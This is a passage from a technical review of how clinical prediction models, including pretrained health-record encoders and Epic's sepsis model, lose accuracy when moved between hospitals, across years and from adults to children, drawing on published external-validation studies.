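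Guo and colleagues found that the Stanford encoder processed 51 per cent fewer coded events in Toronto and 31 per cent fewer in Boston than encoders pretrained locally, because its vocabulary covered fewer of the local codes. Both datasets had been converted to OMOP, the common data model that the Stanford encoder requires, so these losses are in addition to any from the conversion. The encoder still predicted well with locally fitted heads, so many of the lost events were probably redundant for the eight outcomes in that study.

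Like a moved encoder, boosted trees moved unchanged cannot use a code that never occurred at the source hospital, because they have no column for it. Trees trained at the target hospital have columns for whatever that hospital records. A moved encoder is therefore at a disadvantage against local trees, regardless of how well it learned clinical patterns. A better code mapping or a larger vocabulary could reduce that disadvantage.

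### How much each hospital records

Two hospitals can use all the same codes and still fill their records at very different rates. Jeanselme and colleagues report that patients averaged 118.4 "distinct events" per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford, and they cite the gap as an example of why a Stanford encoder might do badly at Columbia. The label "distinct events" is misleading because the measure allows at most one event per day, so it counts the days on which a patient's record has any entry. When every entry is counted, Stanford's figures are higher in three of the four categories they list.

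| Average per patient per year | Columbia | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Days with any entry | 118.4 | 28.6 |
| Diagnoses | 98.9 | 57.4 |
| Drugs | 84.3 | 133.2 |
| Procedures | 45.8 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory tests | 817.0 | 1,717.5 |

Adding the four kinds of entry and dividing by the number of days gives roughly 9 entries per active day at Columbia and 70 at Stanford. These are crude ratios of averages with enormous spread, but they suggest that Columbia's entries are scattered over many days and Stanford's are concentrated in a few. The Stanford column covers only the small public sample of patients, who may differ from those the Stanford lab used to train CLMBR-T-base.

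Intensive care offers a better comparison, because Burkhart and colleagues put records from three health systems into one format and ran the same tokenizer over all of them. In the first 24 hours, records averaged 652 tokens per patient at the University of Chicago, 538 at Northwestern and 355 in Boston. The tokenizer learned its vocabulary from Boston's records and should cover those best, so it can't explain Boston's low count. Denser records also give an encoder more to learn from. Chicago had fewer stays than Boston (22,000 versus 34,495), but its training portion contained more tokens (59.9 million versus 46.4 million).

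Within a single hospital, a dense patient record is a sign of illness. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' standard five-level scale of physical health (severe, life-threatening disease) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and drug orders on almost seven times as many. A model can therefore learn, correctly, that dense records belong to sick patients, but at a hospital that records more about every patient, the same rule makes ordinary patients look sick.

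Differences in how much hospitals record directly affect count features. Suppose a tree trained in Boston sends patients with five or more potassium results on the first day down a high-risk branch, and a typical Boston patient has three. Chicago's total token count is 1.84 times Boston's. If Chicago measures potassium more often by the same factor, its typical patient has between five and six results and goes down the high-risk branch.

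Recording only whether a test was done, not how often, reduces the differences between hospitals for common tests but helps much less with rare ones. If tests arrive at random at an average rate of m per day, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − e^−m. For a test that Boston runs 0.5 times per patient-day, that chance is 39 per cent. At Chicago's rate, which is 1.84 times as high, it is 60 per cent, so the test would be recorded as done on a minority of patient-days in Boston but a majority in Chicago. Burkhart and colleagues used yes/no inputs for their logistic regression and counts for their boosted trees, and both models lost about the same amount of accuracy when moved.

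The damage is harder to trace in a sequence model. An encoder that receives only the order of events can't tell how much time passes between them. At the average rate, its 300th token comes about 20 hours into a Boston stay and 11 hours into a Chicago one, so a pattern such as "creatinine rises over the last 100 tokens" corresponds to a slower deterioration in Boston than in Chicago. The Stanford model that Jeanselme and colleagues tried at Columbia encodes no ages, dates or gaps between events, and it was moved from records with perhaps 70 entries on an active day to records with 9. Some encoders receive time information, which should help.

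Encoders can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. Three of the six models in the Columbia comparison stop at 2,048 tokens. At the first-day rates above, that would cover nearly six days of intensive care in Boston but only about three in Chicago. Chicago patients would therefore lose the early part of their history sooner, including diagnoses that staff recorded only once.

### Clinical decisions in the data

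Much of the difference in density comes from decisions about whom to test and when. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the ordering and results of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival, whatever the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

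This signal, like the hour of a blood draw, depends on how a hospital organises its testing. Where a standing protocol has nurses draw potassium from every new patient, an order doesn't reflect how worried the staff are. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) list other influences that vary between hospitals and doctors, including budgets, experience and tolerance of uncertainty. Both of Agniel's hospitals were in the same city, so that study shows how strong the signal is but not how well it transfers to other hospitals.

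Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,336 intensive-care stays at one hospital system and tested it on 20,000 at another. One version of the network also received an indicator of whether staff had measured each variable in a given hour. When the network had to recognise from a complete stay whether the patient had developed sepsis, the indicators helped slightly even at the second hospital, raising average precision (a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes) from 0.537 to 0.547. When it had to predict sepsis hour by hour, the indicators produced earlier detections but also more false alarms, and the network without them did slightly better.

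One study used data from a 2019 competition whose organisers kept the records of a third hospital system hidden. Models scored substantially lower on those records, and the drop was larger for models with elaborate features built from measurement patterns than for models with simple indicators or none. Whether someone ordered a test seems to carry over between hospitals better than the details of its timing. This is a concern for pretrained encoders, which can learn those details.

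Admission practice also affects what a code predicts. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia among hospital patients. A later analysis found that patients with asthma were more likely to survive than the others, because doctors more often sent them straight to intensive care. The asthma code in those data reflected both the disease and its local treatment, so it would predict a different outcome at a hospital that kept such patients on an ordinary ward.

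Admission thresholds also affect which patients enter a study. The three-hospital cohort consists of patients who reached intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and these patients will be sicker on average where beds are scarce. In Pavia, rehabilitation wards account for 40 per cent of the admissions in the study, with a median stay of 22 days, compared with 2 days in surgery. The inpatient admission token there often marks the start of a long rehabilitation, a very different event from an emergency admission in Boston.

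Some outcomes depend directly on a hospital's practice. Three of the twelve outcomes that Burkhart and colleagues predict are treatments: mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis and drugs that raise blood pressure. If one hospital puts patients with failing lungs on a ventilator early and another tries oxygen through a mask first, two patients with identical records will have different chances of ventilation, so the relation between record and outcome differs between the hospitals. Laboratory outcomes are affected too, because a hospital that measures potassium four times a day will catch more dangerous values than one that measures it once. None of these transfer studies compares admission or ventilation policies directly, so how much such policies contribute to lost accuracy can only be inferred.

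### Six sources of failure

Lasko and colleagues sort the reasons why a model fails at a new site into experimental sources, which the researcher can control, at least in principle, and inherent sources, which arise from the way hospitals and patients generate the data. The table gives an example of each source and indicates whether a common data model, a shared format to which hospitals map their records, would help.

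| Source of failure | Group | Example | Would a common data model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | experimental | The model relies on chance patterns among the training patients | No |
| Information leak | experimental | Records of sepsis patients stop at onset and all others run to discharge, so late events give away who had no sepsis | No |
| Different definitions | experimental | A potassium of 6.7 is hyperkalaemia for Burkhart and colleagues (6.5 or above) but not for Guo and colleagues (above 7) | Yes for codes and units; researchers must still agree on outcomes |
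| Wrong question | experimental | Doctors use a model of survival in hospital to decide whom to send home | No |
| Different prevalence of causes | inherent | Heart attacks are more common where people exercise less | No |
| Site-specific processes | inherent | Staff differ in which tests they order, when, and on which instruments | Only in part: entries become uniform, decisions do not |

Lasko and colleagues argue that the inherent sources cause many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how much each of the two groups contributes. Of the six sources, overfitting is the one that pretraining on millions of records would most plausibly remedy. A pretrained model could therefore transfer better in a study only because the task-specific model was overfitted, even if neither model handles real differences between hospitals.

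### What a common data model removes

Mapping records to a common data model reconciles differences in table layouts, local code names and, if done carefully, units. Most of these experiments could not run without it, because CLMBR-T-base accepts only records in a compatible form. CLIF, the intensive-care format that Burkhart and colleagues used, goes further than OMOP by reducing each hospital's laboratory and vital-sign codes to a short list of common elements that clinical experts have mapped by hand. The resulting vocabulary has 1,344 tokens, compared with 65,536 for the Stanford encoder. Because the list is short, few of the codes used at one hospital are likely to be missing at another, but anything not on the list is left out.

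A model will not necessarily receive the same tokens from two hospitals that both use OMOP, because a shared format still leaves choices about how to code events. Jeanselme and colleagues ran some models on Columbia's records in OMOP and others on the same records in MEDS, an event format for machine learning. Their MEDS conversion favours the codes the hospital originally used, such as ICD-10 for diagnoses, while the OMOP version uses standard codes such as SNOMED. The same diagnosis at the same hospital can therefore become two different tokens.

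Differences in practice remain even between hospitals that share a format, as with the gap between 355 and 652 tokens. Burkhart and colleagues also trained an encoder at each of three hospitals and measured how well it predicted the next event in 5,000 stays from each hospital. Every encoder did best on records from its own hospital. The Boston encoder had the highest average loss across the hospitals, and they note that Boston's records are older than the others. In their discussion, they list differences that remain after codes are harmonised, including workflow, treatment, outcome frequency and how often staff take measurements.

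A common format can also hide why a result is missing. Hospital B's record for a patient may contain no potassium result because no doctor saw a need for one. Another hospital may have run the test the day before; Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) note in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that one site's data may not hold a patient's complete history. Or the mapping may have dropped the result because it did not cover that code. All three cases look the same in the token sequence, but the first is mildly reassuring about the patient, the second is neutral, and the third could conceal a high potassium of 5.8 mmol/L.

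## How task-specific models fare when moved: external validation and systems in use

Researchers have most often measured the performance lost to these differences in task-specific models, because many hospitals already use ones trained on other institutions' patients. The first version of the Epic sepsis model is among the most scrutinised. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a logistic regression that gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic fitted the weights on pooled data from three health care organisations and gave every customer the same weights, so hospitals that installed the model were using it without retraining.

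### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three organisations whose data Epic had used to develop it, and measured 0.63. At a score of 6, the threshold they examined, the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and had a specificity of 83 per cent, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, of which the model flagged roughly 22 and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 stays without sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

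Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how the two groups defined sepsis rather than from the move, as Singh explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan's summary of the study. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and left out scores that came too late to help. Singh doesn't consider Epic's analysis wrong.

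The choice of which predictions to count can matter more than a change of hospital. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested one model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria, so much of the model's apparent skill probably came from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. A developer's AUROC and an outside one are therefore comparable only if both teams counted the same predictions.

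### One network, nine hospitals

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues used the same method to evaluate the model at nine hospitals in a single network, on more than 800,000 stays between 2020 and mid-2022. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from Lyons and colleagues. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

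A difference in sepsis frequency alone (pure label shift) would not change the AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways too. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, one possible explanation from the researchers is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients. The link between sepsis frequency and AUROC depends heavily on two hospitals, where 12 per cent of stays involved sepsis and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. The link is weak among the other seven. For example, the hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2 per cent had an AUROC of 0.70, while one with a rate of 6.5 per cent had 0.60.

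### The second version learns from local records

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the new version's boosted trees as locally trained, unlike the first version, which had fixed weights. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for local training. According to the company, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

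Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan and up to 0.92 elsewhere, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Even so, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis when each site's threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of cases. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases or raised many more alerts than it expected.

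All four health systems had tuned the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own past records before using it, so the study did not test how it performs when moved unchanged. The gain over the first version could come from local training, from using trees instead of a regression, or from Epic training it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used for the test. Local practice also affected how many patients the model could help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. That rule excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood.

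### Models that lost little

Epic sells several other models, and some have held up much better. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 external validations covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares their results with the figures Epic reports.

| Epic model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | External AUROC | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU mortality | death in hospital, for intensive-care patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
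| Deterioration index | unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | sepsis during the stay | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| End-of-life care index | death, usually within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Patient no-show | a missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Three of the models lost 0.03 or less, and the other three lost more than 0.1. The two that lost least predict deaths and transfers to intensive care, which hospitals record in much the same way. By contrast, sepsis has several competing definitions, and missed appointments presumably depend a good deal on how a clinic books and reminds patients.

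The averages are hard to interpret, partly because Epic offers its models either ready-made or adapted to a hospital's data, and the pooled figures combine the two. The patients also differed. The end-of-life index reached 0.82 in a general population aged 65 or over, but only 0.71 and 0.73 in two studies restricted to cancer patients, who are harder to rank because so many are seriously ill. Even the deterioration index, which averaged 0.79, ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study. Teams may also be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true losses would be larger.

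Some sepsis models perform well at new hospitals. *Sepsis Watch*, a neural network that Duke University Hospital put into routine use, was tested on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in another health system, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025). A later review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), describes the model's performance across health systems as strong and such results as uncommon.

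### Training in one intensive care unit and testing in another

Tests of commercial models rarely include a local model trained on the same patients. Public intensive-care databases allow that comparison.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays at 46 US hospitals from the eICU database. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital, then ran it unchanged on each of the others. Its 82 inputs were vital signs, laboratory values and basic facts about the patient, mostly from the first day, and none described treatment. The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation. At the held-out hospitals it ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the average was only slightly below the cross-validation result. Some of the spread must be noise, because the smallest hospitals contributed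 only about 500 stays.

Calibration also varied widely, with the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranging from 0.56 to 1.43 across hospitals. Johnson and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs with each new hospital's own averages and spreads made no noticeable difference. The result is encouraging for simple physiological models, but all 46 hospitals belonged to the same American remote-monitoring programme, so they probably had more in common than hospitals chosen at random.

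The losses were larger between countries. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on four databases, from Amsterdam, Switzerland, Boston and the eICU hospitals, which together held 311,400 stays. The networks predicted death after the first day in intensive care, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within six hours, and were moved between databases without refitting. They did worse at hospitals they had not been trained on. The largest loss, about 0.2, came when a kidney-injury model moved from Amsterdam to the eICU hospitals. Kidney injury affected 18.6 per cent of the Amsterdam stays and 37.9 per cent of the eICU stays, which suggests the two groups differed in more than location.

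Training on several databases helped. A model trained on three of them usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on only one of the three. A hospital could not have known in advance which single-database model was best without labelled cases of its own. Pooled models scored lower than models trained on the target's own patients, by roughly 0.05 for predicting death in Switzerland, 0.03 for death in Boston and 0.03 for sepsis in either American database. Kidney injury in Switzerland was the exception, with a gap of about 0.14 (0.683 against 0.826). Pooled models also tended to overestimate risk.

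A sepsis model trained on eICU did worse in Boston than a locally trained model, even though its AUROC rose from 0.749 on eICU to 0.769 in Boston. The model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on Boston patients, 0.055 higher than the moved model.

Training methods designed to make models more portable have helped little. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five, all of which favor relationships that hold at more than one hospital, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it at the other three targets.

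Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, had somewhat more success using data on about 400,000 patients from nine databases. They added a penalty that grows when a model's predictions are systematically too high in one database and too low in another. With boosted trees, the penalty reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine by about 1 per cent at four of the nine targets and 3 per cent at a Chinese children's hospital, the least similar target.

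### How many local patients it takes to catch up

A hospital with labelled cases can train its own model, and at some point that model will overtake the moved one. Johnson and colleagues looked for this point at the largest of their test hospitals, where the moved model, recalibrated on local patients, had an AUROC of 0.849. A local model reached only 0.614 when trained on 200 patients and 0.796 when trained on 2,400. There were too few data to find the point at which it would catch up.

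Londschien and colleagues used larger databases. For each target database, they trained boosted trees on the others, then counted how many local patients a purely local model needed to do equally well. For five of their six main databases, it needed about 1,500 to 15,000, depending on the hospital and the outcome. For the children's hospital, 100 patients were enough to match the moved model's predictions of creatinine and lactate, since the moved model had been trained mostly on adults.

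A partial refit falls between these two options. Londschien and colleagues kept the variables and cut-offs in the moved trees and re-estimated only the value at the end of each branch, as a weighted average of the old value and one calculated from local patients. If no local patient reaches a branch, the old value stays. This is the closest equivalent in boosted trees to a frozen encoder with a locally fitted head, and it needs far fewer labels than training new trees. Partial refitting was the best choice for hospitals with a moderate number of patients. Once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients, a new local model was as good or better, and the outside data no longer helped. Epic's recommendation of 35,000 encounters for its second sepsis model falls within that range, although those are hospital and emergency encounters, not intensive-care patients. The numbers would presumably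 be higher for rarer outcomes.

None of these experiments compared a pretrained model with a task-specific one at a new hospital, so they show that models lose performance when moved but not that patient representations solve the problem. Training on several hospitals and partly refitting a model with local cases both reduce the loss without pretraining, so in a fair comparison a pretrained model has to beat task-specific models given the same advantages. Londschien and colleagues note that a large intensive-care foundation model built by Burger and colleagues performed at new sites about as well as a local model trained on several thousand patients, a number similar to that for their own boosted trees.

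The intensive-care models here also differ in their inputs from the count models usually compared with encoders such as CLMBR-T-base. They used about 20 to 100 clinical variables that researchers had chosen and harmonised by hand. The count models depend more on local recording habits and may lose more performance when moved than these figures suggest.

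## Evidence from changes over time and between age groups

The first experiments to compare pretrained and task-specific models under distribution shift varied the year or the patients' age within one health system, without changing the hospital. In the introduction to their 2024 study, Guo and colleagues wrote that models pretrained on patient records were more robust over time and across patient groups, but that sharing them between hospitals was an open question.

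A model can become outdated even if it stays at the same hospital, because staff adopt new treatments, tests and coding rules, and the mix of patients changes.

### Training methods meant to resist change

Before they tried pretraining, several of the same researchers tested domain generalisation, a family of training methods for finding relationships that hold across several datasets. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) divided intensive-care records from one Boston hospital into four periods between 2008 and 2019. Four hours after a patient reached intensive care, neural networks predicted the patient's risk of death, a long stay, sepsis and mechanical ventilation.

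When networks trained on patients from 2008–2010 were applied without retraining to patients from 2017–2019, their AUROC fell most for sepsis, by 0.090. If 11 of 100 patients developed sepsis and staff acted on any predicted risk above 10%, the 2008–2010 results would imply 4 missed cases and 25 false alarms. In 2017–2019, the same networks would miss 5 cases and raise 32 false alarms. Predictions of long stays also got worse, while those of death and ventilation changed less.

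The team then trained networks on records from 2008–2016 with five methods. Most of these push a network towards relationships that hold in every period, and three could also learn from up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. None made the networks reliably more robust than ordinary training on the same years, and no difference in AUROC exceeded 0.050. Ordinary training on 2017–2019 patients helped more, raising AUROC by up to 0.071 over ordinary training on 2008–2016 patients, despite using about a third as many patients. This gain did not always appear for death and ventilation.

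Tests across sites gave similar results. Zhang, Dullerud and Seyyed-Kalantari (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested eight methods on medical images and clinical time series from several sites. They found no consistent gain over ordinary training on the images, and limited gains on the time series under some artificial shifts. Rockenschaub and colleagues later found much the same with five methods across four intensive-care databases.

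### Stanford patients up to nine years later

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining would do better. They predicted four outcomes for adult inpatients at Stanford: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within thirty days. Their encoder was a smaller model related to CLMBR-T-base, with at most 42 million parameters. It learned to predict all the codes for a patient's next day and produced a representation of 800 numbers, which a logistic regression head used to estimate risk.

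In the main experiment, the researchers trained both the encoder and the heads on data from 2009–2012, then tested them without refitting on patients from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021. This is the equivalent in time of moving a model unchanged. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on code counts from the same training years, converted to yes-or-no inputs. It had separate inputs for codes from the last 24 hours, the week before, the month before and any earlier time, and for laboratory results outside the normal range. The findings were similar when they replaced logistic regression with boosted trees for both the encoder's output and the code-based inputs.

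| Outcome | Tested on | AUROC lost by encoder and head | AUROC lost by count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | both later periods, averaged | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within thirty days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The team calculated these losses by subtraction, so 4.5 per cent presumably means a drop of 0.045 in AUROC. For readmission, the encoder had no clear lead over the count model at first, and it lost more over time. For death in hospital, the count model showed no clear decline, so pretraining had little decline to prevent. The encoder still ranked patients better than the count model did in both the early and later periods for every outcome except readmission.

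Guo and colleagues point out that the encoder's advantage in accuracy was larger than its advantage in robustness. Calibration results were mixed. For long stays and deaths in 2017–2021, a network of the same design trained directly on each outcome, without pretraining, was better calibrated than the encoder.

The losses in the table come from encoders pretrained only on data from 2009–2012. The study's largest encoder, pretrained on 1.8 million patients and 382 million coded events, belongs to a separate experiment on scale. In that experiment, the team pretrained encoders on between 36,000 and 1.8 million patients, fitted the heads on admissions from 2009–2019, and tested on 2020–2021. Accuracy generally improved with more patients but, as the team acknowledges, the larger pretraining sets were also more recent, with the smallest ending in 2012 and the largest in 2019. Recent data helped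 in the Boston experiments even when there were fewer patients, so recency may explain part of the gain here.

### Later tests, and task-specific models that aged well

Three of the same researchers also ran a temporal test on a different Stanford encoder. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on 2.7 million patient records to predict the time until each of 8,192 codes next appeared. They scored it on six diagnoses, including stroke and pancreatic cancer, with a time-dependent C statistic. Like the AUROC, this measures how well a model ranks patients, but it also accounts for when the event happens. They used the most recent nine months of Stanford records as the temporal test set.

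Averaged over the six diagnoses, the scores of the best task-specific models fell from 0.807 on the main test set to 0.762 on the later one, a loss of 0.045. MOTOR's fell from 0.859 to 0.838, a loss of 0.021. MOTOR's advantage varied by diagnosis. For fatty liver disease both lost 0.055, whereas for coeliac disease MOTOR lost 0.010 and the best task-specific model lost 0.047. The later, nine-month test set probably also has shorter follow-up than the main one, so some of each loss may reflect a different mix of early and late events.

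More recent work adds little to the comparison. *PORT* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a transformer on surgical records from a single centre and fine-tuned it to predict when a child would deteriorate during an operation. Its AUROC was 0.949 on held-out patients from after 2019, against 0.942 on the main test set. Only 101 of the 37,948 operations in the main test set involved such an event, so this difference is well within the noise. The result suggests that the model's performance held up over time, but not that a task-specific model would have done worse. Nicora and colleagues also ran a temporal test in Pavia, with heads fitted there.

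Some task-specific models keep their accuracy for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* evaluated ten boosted-tree models that predict death in Hong Kong public hospitals. Each was trained on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and all were tested on patients from 2018. The 2008 model reached an AUROC of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878, so using training data nine years older lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The 2013 model performed best.

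The outcomes whose predictions worsened over time in the American studies depend more on how a hospital works. Long stays and transfers to intensive care vary with the supply of beds and with discharge policy, and a sepsis label depends on which tests and treatments staff order. This matches the results for the Epic models, where the models for deaths and transfers lost the least performance between hospitals, except that predictions of transfers worsened over time at Stanford. Pretraining may therefore help most where practice has changed, but four outcomes at one health system are too few to show that.

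A model can also get worse without its AUROC falling. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency patients from 2016–2017 to predict who would be admitted, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC was 0.860 in the training years and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC only to 0.893.

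### From adults to children

Moving a model to a different age group is a larger shift than moving it forward a few years. Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues (2022) note in *Combining adult with pediatric patient data* that decision-support tools built on adult data typically do poorly for children. One reason is that the same measurement means different things at different ages. A heart rate of 140 is alarming in a resting adult but ordinary in a newborn, so an encoder that sorts heart rates into deciles based on adult data would put most newborns in the top decile.

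Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models*, found that a model pretrained on adult inpatients predicted children's outcomes better than count-based logistic regressions trained on children. Both were trained on admissions between 2008 and 2019 and tested on children admitted between January 2021 and August 2022, so the adult model was tested on a later period as well as a different age group. Over 11 outcomes, its average AUROC was 0.902, against 0.868 for the count models, a difference of 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.057).

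The strength of this result depends on whether the heads were fitted to adults' or children's labels. Lemmon and colleagues describe the pretrained model as "trained in adult inpatients", which may or may not include the heads. If the heads were also fitted to adults' labels, a model moved unchanged beat local models, which would be striking. If they were fitted to children's labels, the result shows that using an encoder trained on adults gave better predictions from those labels than using counts. That is still useful to a children's ward, where outcomes such as death are rare, but it is an easier test than moving the whole model unchanged.

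The adult records gave the encoder much information that also applies to children in the same health system, including local codes, laboratories and ordering habits. Count models can learn these local patterns too, but only from the smaller number of children with labels. The comparison therefore can't separate medical knowledge that holds at any age from familiarity with the institution.

Some researchers have since argued for pretraining on children's records directly. *TEDDY* (2026) presents what its team describes as the first generative record model for children, built from the diagnoses of 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital. *PedsFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) was pretrained on 65,228 hospitalisations that included paediatric intensive care, from three hospitals in two health systems. Its encoder keeps measurements as exact numbers, which avoids the problem of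 adult cut-offs, and receives the child's age at the start of the record. With simple heads on frozen representations, it performed about as well as boosted trees at predicting early death in hospital and the start of drugs that raise blood pressure. Neither paper shows whether an encoder pretrained on children would beat one pretrained on adults at the same task, but *PedsFM* shows that matching the age group doesn't guarantee better performance than task-specific models.

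### What a change of year leaves out

The Stanford encoder lost many events in Toronto because its vocabulary lacked local codes. A temporal test at Stanford hardly measures this problem, because later records still contain Stanford's care-site codes, most of the old codes remain in use, and laboratories mostly report in the same units.

Local routine, such as the hour at which staff draw blood, is a more serious problem for predicting performance at a new hospital from performance in later years. Ward rounds at the same hospital probably keep much the same timetable over time, so an encoder that has learned it still looks robust in a temporal test. At another hospital, the encoder benefits only from the medical patterns and routines that the two places share.

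Coding can also change abruptly over time. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that accuracy declined slightly over the years and then sharply from October 2015, when American hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The Stanford models were trained on data from before the switch, and their last test used data from after it. Their records were already in OMOP, which maps both code systems to shared concepts and so should have reduced the effect of the switch. The 2022 Boston experiments used only admissions from one bedside record system, which excludes any disruption from a change of system.

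A better design would measure the effect of a model's age separately from the effect of moving it to a new hospital. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained task-specific models on records from a Boston health system and tested them on records from Duke University's. It scored each model on Duke patients from the same calendar year as the training data, then measured how much worse the model did on later Duke patients. The performance of a model fitted to a single year fell 11.5 per cent within two years, on top of any loss from the move. The same design could compare a pretrained encoder with boosted trees.

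Steinberg and colleagues come closest to testing one encoder across both time and place. They kept the MOTOR encoder from Stanford frozen, fitted heads on Boston patients, and compared it with task-specific models trained from the start on Boston patients. The Boston data lacked 55 per cent of the features that MOTOR used at Stanford. MOTOR's average lead over the best task-specific model was 0.037 in Boston, against 0.076 on the later Stanford sample. Its lead of 0.052 on Stanford's main test set is a fairer reference, because there, as in Boston, the task-specific models had learned from the same hospital and period, whereas in the later Stanford test they were out of date. By that measure, MOTOR lost more than a quarter of its lead in Boston. For coeliac disease, the lead shrank from 0.073 at Stanford to 0.003 in Boston.

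## Pretrained models moved unchanged

Steinberg and colleagues fitted new heads in Boston, but a hospital with no labelled cases has to use both the encoder and the head unchanged. Few researchers have tested how well that works. According to *Transformer patient embedding using electronic health records enables patient stratification*, most teams that learn patient representations from unlabelled records evaluate them only internally.

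The same paper describes an encoder trained on records from eMERGE, an American research network that links medical records to genetic data. The researchers ran it on the records of 840,000 University of Washington patients. It reconstructed patients' sequences of events with a mean precision of 0.862 and a mean recall of 0.852, less well than on its original data. A companion model was right 79.6 per cent of the time when judging whether two stretches of record belonged to the same patient, about as often as on the training data. Good scores on such tasks show that an encoder can still represent another hospital's records, but not that the risks a head computes from its output are accurate.

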